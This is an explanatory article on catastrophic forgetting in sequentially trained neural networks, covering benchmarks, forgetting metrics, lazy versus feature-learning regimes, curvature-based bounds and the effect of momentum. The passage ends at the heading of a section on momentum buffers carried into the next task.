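# Catastrophic forgetting in sequential training: how momentum, width and architecture change what a neural network retains

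## What is catastrophic forgetting, and how is it measured?

Catastrophic forgetting is a neural network's large loss of performance on earlier tasks when it continues training on later tasks without the earlier data. A network that has learned to tell cats from dogs, and then trains only on pictures of cars and trucks, can end up barely better than chance at telling cats from dogs. Cognitive scientists described the effect at the end of the 1980s, often calling it catastrophic interference. Most work on it is now part of continual learning, the area of machine learning that deals with data that change over time.

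Catastrophic forgetting makes large networks expensive to update. Training a finished network on new data alone damages what it already does well. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting*, a review by van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi (2024), reports that practitioners in industry therefore tend to retrain the whole network from scratch on old and new data together. For a large network, this means another long and costly training run.

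How much a network forgets depends partly on the tasks and partly on choices about the network and its training, such as optimiser settings or layer width. Comparing those choices requires some knowledge of how training works and a score for forgetting, though the usual score is easy to misread.

### Training on a single task

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, its weights. It turns an input, such as the pixel values of an image, into an output, such as one score for each possible label. The calculation runs through a series of layers. In the simplest design, the fully connected network or multilayer perceptron (MLP), each layer takes a list of numbers $x$, multiplies it by a matrix of weights $W$, adds another list of adjustable numbers $b$, and applies a simple non-linear function $\phi$:

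$$h = \phi(Wx + b)$$

A common choice for $\phi$ is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The result $h$ becomes the input of the next layer. Each entry of $h$ is one unit of the layer, and the units' values for a given input are the features the network computes from it. Width is the number of units in a layer, and depth is the number of layers. Convolutional networks, a standard design for images, slide small sets of weights across the picture. Each set produces one channel of output, and the number of channels serves as the layer's width.

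Even a small network has many weights. *Three scenarios for continual learning* (van de Ven and Tolias, 2019) used an MLP with two hidden layers of 400 units to recognise handwritten digits. With 784 inputs, one for each pixel of a 28 × 28 image, and ten outputs, one for each digit, the network has 478,410 weights and biases.

Training uses a measure of error called the loss, which for classification is usually cross-entropy. The network converts its scores into probabilities, and the loss on one example is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct label. The loss is 0.11 if that probability is 0.9 and 2.30 if it is 0.1. The gradient of the loss contains, for each weight, the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases, so a small step against the gradient lowers the loss.

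Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) takes such steps over and over, using a small batch $B$ of training examples each time:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\, \nabla L_B(w)$$

Here $w$ stands for all the weights, $L_B$ is the average loss on the batch, and $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. An epoch is one pass through the training data. Plain SGD uses only this rule, while SGD with momentum also adds a fraction of the previous update to each new one.

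### Moving to a second task

When a network has finished training on task 1 and the batches come only from task 2, the update rule stays the same, but the loss measures errors on task 2 alone. The loss therefore doesn't penalize a step that helps on task 2 but ruins performance on task 1. The weights move away from the values that suited task 1, and accuracy on task 1 falls.

The forgetting comes from the order of training, not from a lack of room in the network. As van de Ven and colleagues stress, the same network can learn both tasks if the batches mix examples from the two.

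A neural network trained on a second task does not necessarily forget the first completely. *An Empirical Investigation of Catastrophic Forgetting in Gradient-Based Neural Networks* (Goodfellow, Mirza and colleagues, 2013) compares neural networks with simpler learners whose loss is convex, meaning roughly that it has a single lowest point. Such a learner finishes task 2 at the same place whatever its starting weights were, so it keeps nothing of task 1 except what the two tasks share. A neural network's loss usually has many low points, so its starting weights influence where training ends, and some of task 1 can survive. How much survives varies a great deal and has to be measured by experiment.

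Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen showed in 1989 how quickly a network can forget, using simple addition. As *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) describes, they trained a network on the 17 sums of single digits that involve a one until it answered all of them correctly, then trained it on the 17 sums that involve a two. Within one to five rounds of the new training, correct answers on the old sums fell to 20%. After five more rounds they fell to 1%, and by round 15 the network got none of them right. Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues had expected milder damage, conjecturing in 1986 that the many small weight changes made in learning a new task would mostly cancel out in their effect on old ones. People forget far more gradually, as a 1959 study of learned word pairs had found, and this contrast led McCloskey and Cohen to call the network's forgetting catastrophic.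 *Connectionist models of recognition memory* (Ratcliff, 1990) found the same rapid loss of well-learned material in networks that modelled human memory. Several groups worked on remedies during the 1990s, and then interest faded. In 2013, Goodfellow and colleagues remarked that the problem had received little attention since the revival of deep learning in 2006, and their experiments showed that modern networks still had it.

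### Lazy and feature-learning regimes

Forgetting happens because weights move, so it matters how far they move and what changes inside the network when they do. For small movements, calculus supplies an approximation:

$$f(x; w) \approx f(x; w_0) + J(x)\,(w - w_0)$$

The left side is the network's output for input $x$ with its current weights $w$. On the right, $w_0$ is the starting weights, and $J(x)$ is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to each weight, evaluated at $w_0$. The approximation is linear in the weights, which makes it much easier to analyse, though it can still depend on $x$ in a complicated way.

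Any smooth model follows its linear approximation at the very beginning of training. *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2018) gave the name lazy training to the more surprising case in which the model stays close to this approximation until training stops. In this lazy regime, the weights move so little that $J(x)$ hardly changes, so its entries act as fixed features and training only adjusts how much each one counts. In the feature-learning regime, which many papers call the rich regime, the internal features change substantially.

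A toy model with two weights shows how a network can fit its data while its weights barely move. Its output is $\alpha(uv - 1)x$, and $u$ and $v$ both start at 1, so the output starts at zero. The correct output is $x$.

With $\alpha = 1$, the product $uv$ has to reach 2, so both weights grow to about 1.41. The linear approximation at those weights gives $0.83x$, which is 17% too low. With $\alpha = 100$, the product only has to reach 1.01, so both weights grow to about 1.005 and the linear approximation gives $0.998x$. Both models fit the data perfectly, but if $ux$ is the model's internal feature, it changes by 41% with $\alpha = 1$ and by 0.5% with $\alpha = 100$.

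Chizat and colleagues proved a general version of this. For a model whose output starts at zero, and over a fixed training time, the distance the weights travel shrinks in proportion to $1/\alpha$, and their gap from the linear model's weights shrinks in proportion to $1/\alpha^2$. Laziness thus depends on scale, which designers often set without noticing when they choose how to initialise the weights or normalise a layer. *From Lazy to Rich* (2024) explains that small initial weights typically lead to the rich regime.

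Researchers often describe the lazy and feature-learning regimes using the tangent kernel, $K(x, x') = J(x)J(x')^\top$, which measures how much a small gradient step on example $x'$ changes the output for example $x$. If $x'$ belongs to the new task and $x$ to the old one, this change is the kind of side effect that produces forgetting. *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks* (2019) distinguishes the regimes by this kernel, which stays fixed in lazy training and changes when the network learns features.

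Training can fall anywhere between the lazy and rich extremes. In *The Importance of Being Lazy*, Graldi, Breccia and colleagues (2025) control where it falls with a single number, $\gamma_0$, which sets the scaling of the network's output and learning rate. Values near 0 produce lazy training, and a value of 1 produces the rich regime.

A lazy network changes its old features less, which seems like it should help it remember, but it also tends to learn less well. When Chizat and colleagues pushed convolutional networks into the lazy regime, performance dropped until it was no better than that of some classical linear methods. In one set of experiments in *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks*, test error fell with the number of training examples $p$ roughly as $p^{-1/3}$ for lazy training and as $p^{-1/2}$ for feature learning. At those rates, 64 times as much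 data divides the error by 4 in lazy training and by 8 in feature learning. Whether feature learning did better depended on the data and the architecture.

### The benchmarks

Most experiments on forgetting build their task sequences from an existing image collection. Two of the standard sequences come from MNIST, which has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits.

In Permuted MNIST, every task is to recognise the ten digits, but each task has its own fixed shuffle of the pixels. Goodfellow and colleagues used a pair of such tasks to imitate a case where the underlying structure stays the same and only the input format changes, as when a Spanish speaker learns Italian. In principle, a network could keep what it had learned about how pen strokes form digits and learn only a new map from pixels to strokes. But the first-layer weights of their networks looked much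 the same before and after the switch, which suggested to them that the higher layers had adapted instead. Later versions use longer sequences, and van de Ven and Tolias trained on ten permutations in a row. The shuffling makes the inputs of different tasks statistically unrelated, but it does not make any single task harder for a fully connected network, whose architecture does not depend on which pixels are neighbours.

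Rotated MNIST changes the input more gently. *Wide Neural Networks Forget Less Catastrophically* (Mirzadeh, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2022) uses five tasks with the digits rotated by 0, 22.5, 45, 67.5 and 90 degrees, so neighbouring tasks resemble each other. Other versions have nearly the same name. The one in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, 2017) has 20 tasks, with angles between 0 and 180 degrees and only 1,000 training examples per task.

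Split CIFAR-100 takes a collection of small colour photographs in 100 classes, with 500 training images per class, and divides the classes into groups that the network learns one after another. The inputs stay broadly similar, since all of them are photographs of objects, but the labels change. Mirzadeh and colleagues use 20 tasks of 5 classes, while other studies use 10 tasks of 10 classes. The difference matters when comparing results. If the network knows which group an image belongs to, guessing gives 20% accuracy with 5 classes per task and 10% with 10. The first task is also followed by 19 more rounds of training in the 20-task version, but only 9 in the 10-task version.

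Training length varies just as much. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato normally train on each example once, the width experiments of Mirzadeh and colleagues use five epochs per task, and the same group's *Architecture Matters in Continual Learning* (2022) uses ten on Split CIFAR-100. Two results on Split CIFAR-100 can therefore differ for reasons unrelated to the networks.

### Does the network know which task it faces?

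It makes a large difference whether the network is told which task a test image comes from. Van de Ven and Tolias distinguish three settings. In the task-incremental setting, the network is told the task at test time. In the domain-incremental setting, it is not told the task, but it does not need this information because every task has the same set of possible answers. In the class-incremental setting, the network has to choose among the classes from all the tasks so far, so it must in effect infer the task.

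They ran the same sequence, Split MNIST, under all three. It divides the digits into five pairs: 0 and 1, 2 and 3, and so on. The table gives average accuracy over all five tasks after sequential training with no protection against forgetting, and after joint training on all the data.

| Setting | What the network must decide | Sequential training | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task-incremental | Which digit of a known pair | 87.2% | 99.7% |
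| Domain-incremental | First or second digit of an unknown pair (even or odd) | 59.2% | 98.4% |
| Class-incremental | Which of the ten digits | 19.9% | 97.9% |

All three rows use the same sequence of training images. In the domain-incremental setting, sequential training ends slightly above the 50% expected from guessing. In the class-incremental setting, its score is almost exactly what a network would get if it classified nearly all images from the last pair correctly and none from the other four pairs. These networks trained for 2,000 steps per task with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight, so the figures do not describe plain SGD.

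The task-incremental setting is the mildest. In its most common implementation, the network has a separate output layer, or head, for each task, and the experimenter uses the head that matches the test image. Training on task 2 then leaves the output weights of task 1 unchanged, so only changes to the shared layers can cause forgetting. Keeping a separate network for each task would remove forgetting altogether, and van de Ven and colleagues conclude that preventing forgetting is not difficult in this setting. The challenge is to share knowledge between tasks. Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, prefer to test with a single head for all classes, partly because a real system seldom receives a task label with each input.

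In the studies by Mirzadeh and colleagues, Rotated MNIST is domain-incremental and Split CIFAR-100 is task-incremental. Permuted MNIST is usually domain-incremental too. The same image collection can be used in different settings. For example, *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu, 2020) uses CIFAR-100 to test shifting inputs. Every task in its sequence has the same broad categories, but the kinds of object that represent each category change from one task to the next.

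### Three scores

The experiments on addition in 1989 counted how many old answers the network still got right. Work with longer sequences follows Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, who test the network on every task each time it finishes one and write the results in a matrix. Let $a_{t,i}$ be the accuracy on task $i$ after training on task $t$, and let $T$ be the number of tasks. Average accuracy is the mean over all tasks at the end of the sequence:

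$$A_T = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} a_{T,i}$$

Learning accuracy is the mean of the accuracies that the network reaches directly after training on each task:

$$LA_T = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} a_{i,i}$$

Average forgetting is the drop from a task's best accuracy to its final accuracy, averaged over every task except the last, which no later training has had a chance to damage:

$$F = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=1}^{T-1}\left(\max_{t<T} a_{t,i} - a_{T,i}\right)$$

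The maximum in the last formula comes from Chaudhry and colleagues. In their example, accuracy on a task is 0.7, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 over four rounds of training, so forgetting is 0.3, the drop from the peak of 0.8 to the final 0.5. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato use a related score, backward transfer, which measures the change from the accuracy directly after learning the task, here −0.2. The two scores differ only in sign when accuracy on a task peaks right after training on it. Other scores include how quickly a network relearns an old task. In *Does the Adam Optimizer Exacerbate Catastrophic Forgetting?*, Ashley, Ghiassian and Sutton (2021) found that switching between scores can reverse a study's conclusions.

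Here is an invented network, A, with three tasks. Each row shows test accuracy in percent after one stage of training.

| Network A | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After task 1 | 96 | – | – |
| After task 2 | 80 | 94 | – |
| After task 3 | 60 | 76 | 95 |

Average accuracy is the mean of the bottom row, (60 + 76 + 95) / 3 = 77. Learning accuracy is the mean of the diagonal, (96 + 94 + 95) / 3 = 95. Accuracy on task 1 fell from 96 to 60, a loss of 36 points, and accuracy on task 2 fell from 94 to 76, a loss of 18, so average forgetting is 27 points.

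Now take a second invented network, B, which learned each task less well.

| Network B | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After task 1 | 84 | – | – |
| After task 2 | 79 | 82 | – |
| After task 3 | 72 | 76 | 83 |

B's learning accuracy is 83 and its average forgetting is (12 + 6) / 2 = 9, a third of A's. Its average accuracy is (72 + 76 + 83) / 3 = 77, the same as A's. B had less accuracy to lose because it learned the tasks less well in the first place, so comparing forgetting alone would make it look far better at continual learning than A, even though the two are equally accurate at the end of the sequence.

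The three scores are tied together by arithmetic. When accuracy on every task peaks right after training on it,

$$A_T = LA_T - \frac{T-1}{T}\,F$$

A's average accuracy is 95 − (2/3 × 27) = 77, and B's is 83 − (2/3 × 9) = 77. If two networks have the same learning accuracy, the one that forgets less also finishes with higher average accuracy, and its lower forgetting score means better retention. If their learning accuracies differ, a low score may reflect strong retention, weak learning, or a mixture. A network that never does better than guessing has nothing to forget, so its forgetting score is zero.

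Average accuracy can be the same for a network that forgets an old task and one that fails to learn a new one. Van de Ven and colleagues compare a network that scores 0% on the first of two tasks and 100% on the second with a rigid one that scores 100% and 0%. Both average 50%, but their learning accuracy and forgetting scores differ. If the first network mastered task 1 before losing it, its learning accuracy and forgetting score are both 100, while the rigid network's are 50 and 0.

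Real networks show the same pattern as A and B. Mirzadeh and colleagues trained several architectures on Split CIFAR-100, with 20 tasks and ten epochs on each, and two of the convolutional networks had the same average accuracy, 56.8%. WRN-10-10, which is wide and shallow, had a learning accuracy of 86.7% and an average forgetting of 31.7 points. ResNet-101, which is much deeper, had a learning accuracy of 65.7% and an average forgetting of 9.2 points. Learning accuracy on this benchmark varies by around five points between runs because each run groups the classes differently, but the 21-point gap is well beyond that. The deeper network retained more of what it learned, but it learned so much less that its final accuracy was no higher.

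Longer training also worsened backward transfer when Lopez-Paz and Ranzato trained an ordinary network with plain SGD on their version of Rotated MNIST. Backward transfer was −0.08 with one epoch per task, −0.25 with two and −0.40 with five. Learning accuracy, calculated by substituting backward transfer for forgetting in the formula above, rose from about 0.61 to 0.73 to 0.81. Having learned less explains only part of the network's apparent retention after one epoch, because average accuracy also fell with longer training, from 0.53 to 0.49 to 0.43. When the same network trained on all the tasks in shuffled order, additional epochs raised accuracy from 0.83 to 0.89.

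One possible fix is to measure the loss as a share of what the network had learned. Graldi and colleagues argue that ordinary average forgetting makes it hard to compare networks fairly when their performance levels differ, and they replace it with a forgetting rate, the average relative drop in accuracy. If each drop is measured relative to the accuracy directly after learning, network A loses 28% of what it had learned and network B loses 11%. B still looks much better, and it did keep a larger share, but this measure does not show that both networks end at the same accuracy. Relative scores are also affected by guessing, which limits how much accuracy a network can lose. On a task with five classes, accuracy rarely falls much below 20%, so a network that starts from 66% can lose only about 46 points, while one that starts from 87% can lose 67.

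Another metric, intransigence, measures poor learning directly. Chaudhry and colleagues define it as the gap in accuracy, on a task just learned, between a reference network trained on all the data so far and the sequentially trained network. If a reference network scored 96% on each of the three invented tasks, the average gap would be 1 point for A and 13 points for B.

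## Why does learning a new task damage an old one?

Each training step on task 2 is computed from task 2's loss alone, but it changes weights that task 1 also depends on. For one small step, calculus gives the resulting change in task 1's loss almost exactly. Over the whole of task 2, it gives a rougher estimate, which depends on how far the weights move and how steeply task 1's loss rises along the way.

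### One step

Let $g_1$ and $g_2$ be the gradients of the two losses, $L_1$ and $L_2$, at the current weights $w$. Plain SGD changes the weights by $-\eta g_2$. To find the effect on $L_1$, multiply the change in each weight by the rate at which $L_1$ rises with that weight, and add up the results:

$$L_1(w - \eta g_2) - L_1(w) \approx -\eta\, g_1 \cdot g_2$$

Here $g_1 \cdot g_2$ is the inner product of the two gradients. The formula omits terms of order $\eta^2$, so its error shrinks quickly as the steps get smaller.

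In a network with two weights and a learning rate of 0.01, let the gradient of the task 1 loss $L_1$ be $g_1 = (3, 4)$ and the gradient of the task 2 loss be $g_2$. If $g_2$ is also $(3, 4)$, the gradients are aligned. Their inner product is 25 and a step on task 2 lowers $L_1$ by about 0.25, so training on task 2 also improves task 1. If $g_2$ is $(-3, -4)$, the gradients are opposed and the step raises $L_1$ by about 0.25, which is called interference. If $g_2$ is $(4, -3)$, the gradients are orthogonal (at right angles), so their inner product is zero and $L_1$ hardly changes. Unrelated directions in a space with many dimensions are usually close to orthogonal, which is one proposed reason why wide networks forget less.

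The formula in *Mitigating Forgetting in Continual Learning with Selective Gradient Projection* (2026) applies to any update direction, so with momentum, $g_2$ is replaced by the whole update, including the gradients the optimiser has stored.

How often gradients conflict depends on the data. *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Streaming Generative and Predictive Learning via Stateful Replay* (2025) classifies the gradients as conflicting when data is split by digit pair or by airline, but found that they mostly did not conflict when data was split by time. The inner product of the gradients is a sum over weights, so weights in the same network can contribute terms of opposite sign. In the language models of *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026), 50–75% of the weights contributed a negative term, which pushes the old loss up, and the remaining 25–50% contributed a positive one.

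When training on task 1 has just finished, $L_1$ is near a minimum and $g_1$ is close to zero, so the inner product is close to zero whatever task 2 is. The first step therefore does almost no damage. But it moves the weights off the minimum, and from there $L_1$ rises in the direction of travel. If task 2 keeps pushing the same way, $g_1$ and $g_2$ are now opposed. Graldi and colleagues give the speed of this process for a squared-error loss and very small steps:

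$$\frac{dL_1}{dt} = -\sum_{i,j} e_i\, K(x_i, x_j)\, e_j$$

Here $i$ runs over the examples of task 1 and $j$ over those of task 2, $e$ is the correct output minus the network's output, and $K$ is the tangent kernel. If the network fits every old example exactly, all the $e_i$ are zero, so forgetting begins at a rate of zero and speeds up as errors on the old examples appear. The equation holds in both the lazy and the feature-learning regime.

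### A whole task

Suppose training on task 1 ends at weights $w_1$ and training on task 2 ends at $w_2$, and let $\Delta = w_2 - w_1$. The Hessian $H$ of $L_1$ is the matrix of its second derivatives at $w_1$, which describes how the loss curves in every direction. Since the gradient there is about zero, the curvature supplies the first term that matters:

$$L_1(w_2) - L_1(w_1) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta^\top H \Delta \le \tfrac{1}{2}\lambda_{\max}\|\Delta\|^2$$

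Here $\lambda_{\max}$, the largest eigenvalue of $H$, is the curvature in the most sharply curved direction, and $\|\Delta\|$ is the straight-line distance between the two sets of weights.

For a single weight $w$, let $L_1 = \lambda(w - w_1)^2$. The curvature is $2\lambda$, so the bound equals the loss increase. With $\lambda = 1$, moving $w$ by 0.5 from $w_1$ raises the loss by 0.25. Doubling $\lambda$ doubles the increase to 0.5. Doubling the distance instead, with $\lambda$ still 1, quadruples it to 1.

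With more weights, the increase in loss also depends on the direction of the move. If the curvature is 10 along one weight and 0.1 along another, a move of length 1 raises the loss by 5 along the sharp direction and by 0.05 along the flat one, although the bound is 5 in both cases.

### Learning rate, batch size and dropout

In 2020, Mirzadeh, Farajtabar and colleagues used this bound in *Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning* to explain why ordinary training settings affect forgetting. A high learning rate tends to lead SGD to flatter minima, which reduces the curvature, but it also moves the weights further, so the researchers started with a high rate and lowered it after each task. Small batches also limit curvature along the training path. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, flattens the minimum and keeps the weights small, so the solutions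 to different tasks lie closer together.

To test the idea, they trained networks on Rotated and Permuted MNIST with many combinations of settings, all reaching roughly 90% accuracy on task 2. Forgetting correlated strongly with $\lambda_{\max}\|\Delta\|^2$. They then separated the two tasks on Permuted MNIST. The "stable" regime used dropout, learning-rate decay and batches of 16, while the "plastic" regime used batches of 256 without dropout or learning-rate decay.

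| Task 1 regime | Task 2 regime | Largest curvature of task 1 | Distance moved | Forgetting score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 2.19 | 73.1 | 1.61 |
| Stable | Plastic | 2.21 | 174.4 | 4.77 |
| Plastic | Stable | 7.72 | 74.7 | 12.45 |
| Plastic | Plastic | 7.73 | 178.4 | 19.37 |

The training regime on task 1 determines the curvature, and the regime on task 2 determines the distance. Compared with the plastic–plastic run, reducing the curvature by a factor of 3.5 reduced forgetting by a factor of 4, while reducing the distance by a factor of 2.4 reduced forgetting by a factor of only 1.6. The bound squares the distance, so it fell by a factor of almost 6 in the second case. It predicts the direction of both effects correctly but their size poorly.

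The main comparison used 20 tasks with one epoch each. "Naive" SGD left out the stabilising techniques. Forgetting is in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Naive SGD: average accuracy | Naive SGD: forgetting | Stable SGD: average accuracy | Stable SGD: forgetting | Joint training: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permuted MNIST | 44.4% | 53 | 80.1% | 9 | 86.5% |
| Rotated MNIST | 46.3% | 52 | 70.8% | 10 | 87.3% |
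| Split CIFAR-100 | 40.4% | 31 | 59.9% | 8 | 64.8% |

Stable SGD also beat several methods designed to prevent forgetting, including two that store old examples, but it learned the tasks less well. Calculated from the formula that links the three scores, learning accuracy fell from about 96% to 80% on Rotated MNIST, from 95% to 89% on Permuted MNIST and from 70% to 68% on Split CIFAR-100. The learning-rate decay is a likely cause, because on the MNIST benchmarks the rate dropped by 45% after every task and was below 0.5% of its starting value by the tenth. Some of the lower forgetting therefore reflects weaker learning, though the large gains in average accuracy show that retention improved too. All of these runs used SGD with momentum, and the recipe changed several settings at once, so the table does not show how much each contributed.

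### What later work kept and corrected

The split into distance and curvature is still used. In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) applied it to language models, replacing the largest curvature with the curvature in the direction the weights move. They pretrained small models with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which computes each gradient at a slightly worse nearby point and so favours flat regions. They then fine-tuned the models on new data and measured the rise in loss on the pretraining data. In a model with 60 million weights, fine-tuning on computer code raised that loss by about 0.1 after SAM and by about 0.5 after standard pretraining. Both versions reached the same loss on the code, so weaker learning can't explain the gap. Higher peak learning rates in pretraining also reduced forgetting, even when they made the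 pretrained model slightly worse. A short extra phase of SAM on an existing model with a billion weights reduced forgetting by 31% after fine-tuning on mathematics.

Training on a new task moves the weights disproportionately along the directions in which the old task's loss curves most sharply. In *On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that nearly 10% of the update lay along the sharpest 0.06% of directions. This alignment made forgetting roughly a thousand times larger than a random move of the same length would have caused. It appeared even when the old task was classifying images and the new one was judging the sentiment of sentences. The result corrects the earlier assumption by Mirzadeh and colleagues that the move is random relative to the sharp directions. In a space with many dimensions, a random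 move would mostly miss those few directions, so the damage should fall far below the bound.

The alignment between the task 2 gradient and the directions in which the old loss curves sharply has been traced to the weights left by task 1. Training tends to concentrate each weight matrix on a few strong directions. The task 2 gradient and the curvature of the old loss both depend on these matrices, which pushes the gradient and the sharply curved directions into the same small part of the weight space. A network with a single layer of weights doesn't have this problem, and in experiments deeper networks had more of it. The proof covers only the first step on task 2, in networks without non-linear functions.

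### Which layers change

The bound treats all the weights as one long list. Ramasesh and colleagues studied the layers separately in three types of convolutional network. They split CIFAR-10, a ten-class relative of CIFAR-100, into two tasks of five classes and trained with a momentum of 0.9, typically for 30 epochs per task, which was long enough to fit the training images perfectly.

Training on task 2 barely changed the features near the input but greatly changed those near the output. Freezing the lowest layers during task 2 had little effect on how well the network learned it. Resetting the highest layers to their values from the end of task 1 significantly improved accuracy on task 1, while resetting the same number of low layers helped much less.

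The new task's output layer starts from random weights, which adds to the damage. Training only that layer for the first few epochs of task 2 reduced forgetting.

A layer can change a lot without causing much loss on the old task. Ramasesh and colleagues describe a method that can tolerate arbitrarily large changes in the higher layers by keeping the weight changes orthogonal to what the old task uses. Moser, Anwar and colleagues (2026), in *Layers Matter*, write forgetting as a sum over layers, each weighted by its largest curvature, and recommend protecting the early layers strongly while letting the later ones move. This and the 2020 finding, which seems to point the other way, can both be right. Early layers may do more damage per unit of movement, while later layers change so much more in ordinary training that they account for most of the loss.

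### Similar and dissimilar tasks

Ramasesh and colleagues also found that the effect of task similarity seemed to reverse between experiments. A network trained to distinguish two kinds of object, such as ships and trucks, forgot less if the second task also used objects than if it used animals. But when the first task had two animal and two object categories, a second task with objects made the network forget the old object categories more than the animal ones.

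One explanation uses a simplified model in which the features stay frozen after task 1 and only the output layer learns. Training on a new image then changes the output for an old image in proportion to the overlap between their features. If the features do not overlap, nothing is forgotten. If the two tasks are identical, the overlap is large, but the new training pushes the outputs the right way. Forgetting should be worst in between, when the features overlap but the required answers differ. Training only on objects does not push a network to represent animals very differently, so its features for animals overlap with those for objects. A network that has learned to separate animals from objects gives the two more distinct features. Researchers tested the prediction by blending the images and labels of the two tasks in different proportions, and forgetting peaked at an intermediate blend.

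Forgetting does not always peak at intermediate task similarity. *The Joint Effect of Task Similarity and Overparameterization on Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) proves for linear regression that the effect of similarity also depends on model size. When the model has only about as many weights as it needs to fit the data, the most dissimilar tasks cause the most forgetting. In the simulated electrical circuits of *Sequential Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting in Differentiable Resistor Networks* (2026), forgetting was greatest when task 2 required the opposite outputs for the same inputs. This fits the frozen-feature model, since identical inputs overlap completely. Similarity between inputs and similarity between outputs affect forgetting differently.

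### Where the local picture breaks down

Both formulas describe the loss close to a particular set of weights. The inner product uses the gradients at the current weights. These gradients change during training, so one measurement at the start of task 2 can't predict the total damage, especially since $g_1$ is then close to zero. Peng and colleagues found that first-order estimates captured little of the forgetting and sometimes predicted an improvement. The curvature formula matched the early rise in loss much better but didn't explain all of the later loss.

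The curvature formula becomes less accurate as the weights move further. *Towards guarantees for parameter isolation in continual learning* (Lanzillotta, Singh and colleagues, 2023) tested it on Rotated MNIST with a network small enough to compute the full Hessian. With a learning rate of 0.00001, the weights moved an average distance of 1.23, the old loss rose by 0.30 and the formula's prediction was off by 0.15. With a learning rate of 0.01, the weights moved 8.19, the loss rose by 2.26 and the prediction was off by 1.55. Graldi and colleagues point out that the bound is uninformative when the weights can move arbitrarily far, as they can in the feature-learning regime. They found that networks with higher curvature forgot more even in that regime, but the bound does not explain this correlation.

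By the time task 3 begins, training on task 2 has moved the weights away from the minimum of task 1. Lanzillotta, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Local vs Global continual learning*, derive an extra term for this, which depends on how each new move combines with the earlier ones. In the one-weight example with $\lambda = 1$, a move of 0.5 on task 2 raises the old loss by 0.25. Moving another 0.5 in the same direction on task 3 adds 0.75, three times as much for the same curvature and distance. If task 3 instead moves the weight back by 0.5, the old loss returns to zero and the network recovers task 1 without seeing its data again.

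## How much does momentum add to forgetting?

A network forgets more of an old task the further its weights move, and momentum makes each gradient move them further. With β = 0.9, a common setting, each gradient eventually moves the weights ten times as far as it would under plain SGD. Networks generally forget more in experiments that raise β at a fixed learning rate. Almost no experiment separates momentum itself from the larger movement, so it is hard to tell which one causes the extra forgetting.

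### How far one gradient moves the weights

Plain SGD uses each gradient once and then discards it. SGD with momentum adds the gradient $g$ to a momentum buffer $v$, a decaying sum of past gradients, and moves the weights by the whole buffer:

$$v \leftarrow \beta v + g, \qquad w \leftarrow w - \eta v$$

Suppose the buffer is empty, one gradient $g$ arrives, and every later gradient is zero. The buffer then holds $g$, $\beta g$, $\beta^2 g$ and so on, and the weights move by $\eta$ times each of these in turn. The total is a geometric series:

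$$\eta g\,(1 + \beta + \beta^2 + \dots) = \frac{\eta}{1-\beta}\, g$$

The effective step size with momentum is $\eta/(1-\beta)$. *Predicting Training Time Without Training* (2020) derives this factor by assuming a constant gradient $g$, for which the momentum buffer levels off at $g/(1-\beta)$.

| β | Movement compared with plain SGD | Effective step size if η = 0.01 | Steps until 99% of the movement is complete |
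|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1× | 0.01 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2× | 0.02 | 7 |
| 0.9 | 10× | 0.1 | 44 |
| 0.99 | 100× | 1 | 459 |

One epoch of MNIST is 469 batches of 128 images, so with β = 0.99 each gradient keeps moving the weights for about an epoch.

Some papers define the update differently. *The Marginal Value of Momentum for Small Learning Rate SGD* (2023) multiplies each new gradient by $1-\beta$ before adding it to the buffer. This cancels the $1/(1-\beta)$ factor, so β changes how many steps each gradient's effect is spread over, but not its total size. Two experiments with β = 0.9 and the same learning rate can therefore have effective step sizes that differ by a factor of ten if they use different definitions.

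At small learning rates, SGD with learning rate $\eta$ and momentum $\beta$ trains almost the same way as plain SGD with a learning rate of $\eta/(1-\beta)$, called the effective learning rate. *The Marginal Value of Momentum* proves that the two stay close. *Dimension-adapted Momentum Outscales SGD* (2025) compared plain SGD to SGD with β values of 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99 on LSTMs, a type of network for sequences such as text. The loss curves were similar at equal effective learning rates, particularly after the early phase of training. *When and Why Momentum Accelerates SGD* (2023) found that the two methods trained at almost the same speed up to a threshold in the effective learning rate, above which momentum was faster.

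A single weight that starts at $w = 1$ with the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}w^2$, which has its minimum at 0, shows how the paths can differ. Plain SGD with a learning rate of 0.1 cuts the distance to the minimum by a tenth at every step, so the weight is at 0.08 after 24 steps and never crosses zero. SGD with β = 0.9 and a learning rate of 0.01 has the same effective step size but starts more slowly, reaching 0.99 after one step. The momentum buffer then accumulates gradients that all point the same way, which carries the weight past the minimum at step 24. By step 35 the weight is 0.15 beyond the minimum, and it then turns back.

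For a loss with curvature $\lambda$, momentum overshoots in this way when $\eta\lambda > (1-\sqrt{\beta})^2$. With β = 0.9 and η = 0.01, it overshoots at any curvature above about 0.26, whereas plain SGD at the same effective step size overshoots only above 10.

### A buffer carried into the next task

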